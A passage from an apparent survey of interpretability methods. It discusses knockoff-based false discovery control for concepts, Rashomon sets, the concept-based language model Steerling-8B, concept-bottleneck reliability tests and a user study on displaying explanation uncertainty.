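Some statisticians don't assign probabilities to explanations and instead limit how often a procedure makes mistakes. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to concepts. They aim to control the false discovery rate, the average share of selected concepts that are irrelevant.

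For each concept, the method generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same relationships with the other concepts but no connection of its own to the outcome. A regression then receives the real concepts and the knockoffs together. Each concept gets the score

$$W_j = |\hat{b}_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|$$

where $\hat{b}_j$ is its coefficient and $\tilde{b}_j$ is that of its knockoff. An irrelevant concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method selects all concepts with scores of at least $t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

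$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and $q$ is the chosen limit.

Xu and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces with artificial labels, so that they knew which concepts mattered. The knockoff method kept the false discovery rate below the 10% limit, while a common form of regression mostly did not. On real tasks, however, the knockoff method selected more than 80% of the concepts, including colour and brightness for handwritten digits in random colours. Under the guarantee, a concept is relevant if its true coefficient is not exactly zero, and learned concepts nearly always have some slight connection to the label. An extra penalty during training, which pushes coefficients to zero, removed colour and brightness from the selection.

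The formula also makes the method unsuitable for short explanations. Because the numerator is at least 1, the method must select at least ten concepts or none to meet a limit of 10%. If only four concepts matter, it will usually select none, however strong their effects are. To select exactly four, the analyst would have to set the limit to at least 25%.

One clear advantage of knockoffs over a posterior is that they don't require a correct model of how concepts lead to outcomes. But according to *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), their guarantee relies entirely on knowing the exact distribution of the variables. A hospital with many old notes could estimate that distribution fairly well, even without knowing what happened to the patients.

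The method doesn't help when concepts are indistinguishable, and the guarantee of Xu and colleagues excludes concepts that are exact combinations of others. If two wordings always agree, replacing one of them with its knockoff must preserve that agreement. The knockoff therefore has the same value as the original on every note, so the original can't consistently outperform it. The test would usually select neither wording, although the posterior probability that one of them matters could be close to 1.

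### Sets of equally good models

Analysts can also report what is common to all the models in a Rashomon set, a group of models with nearly equal accuracy. Li illustrates the need for this with 10,000 simulated credit scores, which depend on four independent features through a simple formula. Five kinds of model predicted the scores with low error but gave the features somewhat different importance. Late payments should be slightly less important than credit utilisation (24 compared with 25), but two of the five models reversed the order.

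Li sees this as a sign that the data can't determine the right explanation. In this example the data can determine it, because the features are independent and the formula is linear, so any model that learned the scores perfectly would give the right importances. The differences are therefore estimation errors, which more data or better training would reduce.

A set of good models requires a tolerance instead of a prior, and a fixed tolerance can keep wrong explanations in the set forever. In the example above, alcohol is 1.6 percentage points less accurate than smoking, so a tolerance of 2 points would keep it in the set even after a million notes. A posterior would have ruled it out long before then. But the set is less misleading when every candidate is wrong. If two concepts were equally imperfect stand-ins for a missing one, both would stay in the set, while a posterior would usually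 concentrate on one by chance.

Li uses a language model to merge a set of explanations into one, which then helps make predictions. This improved accuracy on three business and medical tasks. But the merged explanation doesn't show where the originals disagreed, so it doesn't serve as a report of uncertainty.

### Fixing the concepts before training

Uncertainty about a trained network's concepts exists partly because nobody built those concepts into it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to do so. Its authors, a team at Guide Labs, compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions through them. The score of each possible next word (or part of a word) $y$ is an exact sum:

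$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. An analyst can read the contributions directly, without estimating them from a posterior. By the team's measure, the concept part, which includes unnamed features as well as named concepts, accounted for about 88% of the prediction before the final stage of training.

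The base model of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4% for five similar models. These gaps don't measure the effect of the concepts alone, because the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, by the team's estimate. In the team's experiments with smaller models, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

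Every training run uses the same library of concepts, but two runs can still rely on different concepts from it. Leakage also remains possible, as in the paper's example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how well a shared list of concepts fixes their meanings across models. They trained several bottleneck models independently with the same list, then connected the concept detector of one to the final classifier of another. If "red" represents the same thing in both models, the combination should still work. The table gives the results for images of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, at different weights on the concept labels during training.

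| Weight on concept labels | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with another model's detector | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| **0.1** | 100% | 26% | 57% |
| **0.01** | 99.6% | 21% | 52% |

With a low weight, the models were almost perfectly accurate, but their concepts matched the names barely more often than chance. At a weight of 0.1, training each detector with several classifiers at once raised the swapped accuracy to 49%. With the full weight, swapping lowered accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species by only half a percentage point. A fixed list therefore removes much of the ambiguity if training enforces the labels strongly.

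Detectors can disagree even then. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that the bird had grey legs, and the model named the wrong species.

None of this helps with the question about patients, because a hospital's choice of concepts for its network doesn't change which concepts predict readmission.

### How people use uncertain explanations

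The argument for reporting uncertainty assumes that people will make better decisions with it, and there is little evidence on this. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, ran a controlled experiment in which people judged wines from chemical measurements, some of them imprecise. A model predicted each wine's quality score, and an explanation divided the score into contributions from alcohol, acidity and other properties. One version of the explanation also showed the uncertainty of each contribution. Another shifted weight from imprecise measurements to the others, which for one wine reduced alcohol's contribution from 2.5 to 1.3.

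Participants took significantly longer when they saw the uncertainty. Compared with the plain explanation, showing the uncertainty did not significantly improve the accuracy of their scores or how many wines they correctly accepted or rejected, and it did not significantly change their trust or confidence. Reducing the uncertain contributions increased trust and perceived helpfulness, but not the number of correct decisions.

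Interviews by Wang and colleagues suggest some reasons. One participant believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the model gave it a contribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1. She used the uncertainty to justify adding a point to her own estimate. Another participant saw the uncertainty of the individual contributions and concluded that the total was less certain than he had thought, although its uncertainty had not changed. Others found they understood the model better.

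The experiment could not test the main benefit claimed in the argument. The model was accurate for every wine, so participants had no wrong predictions to catch. The uncertainty also came from the measurements, not from competing accounts of how the model worked. A closer test for the hospital would use artificial patient data with a known concept planted in it. Some clinicians would see only the most probable concept and others the full posterior, and the researchers would count how often each group acted on the wrong concept.
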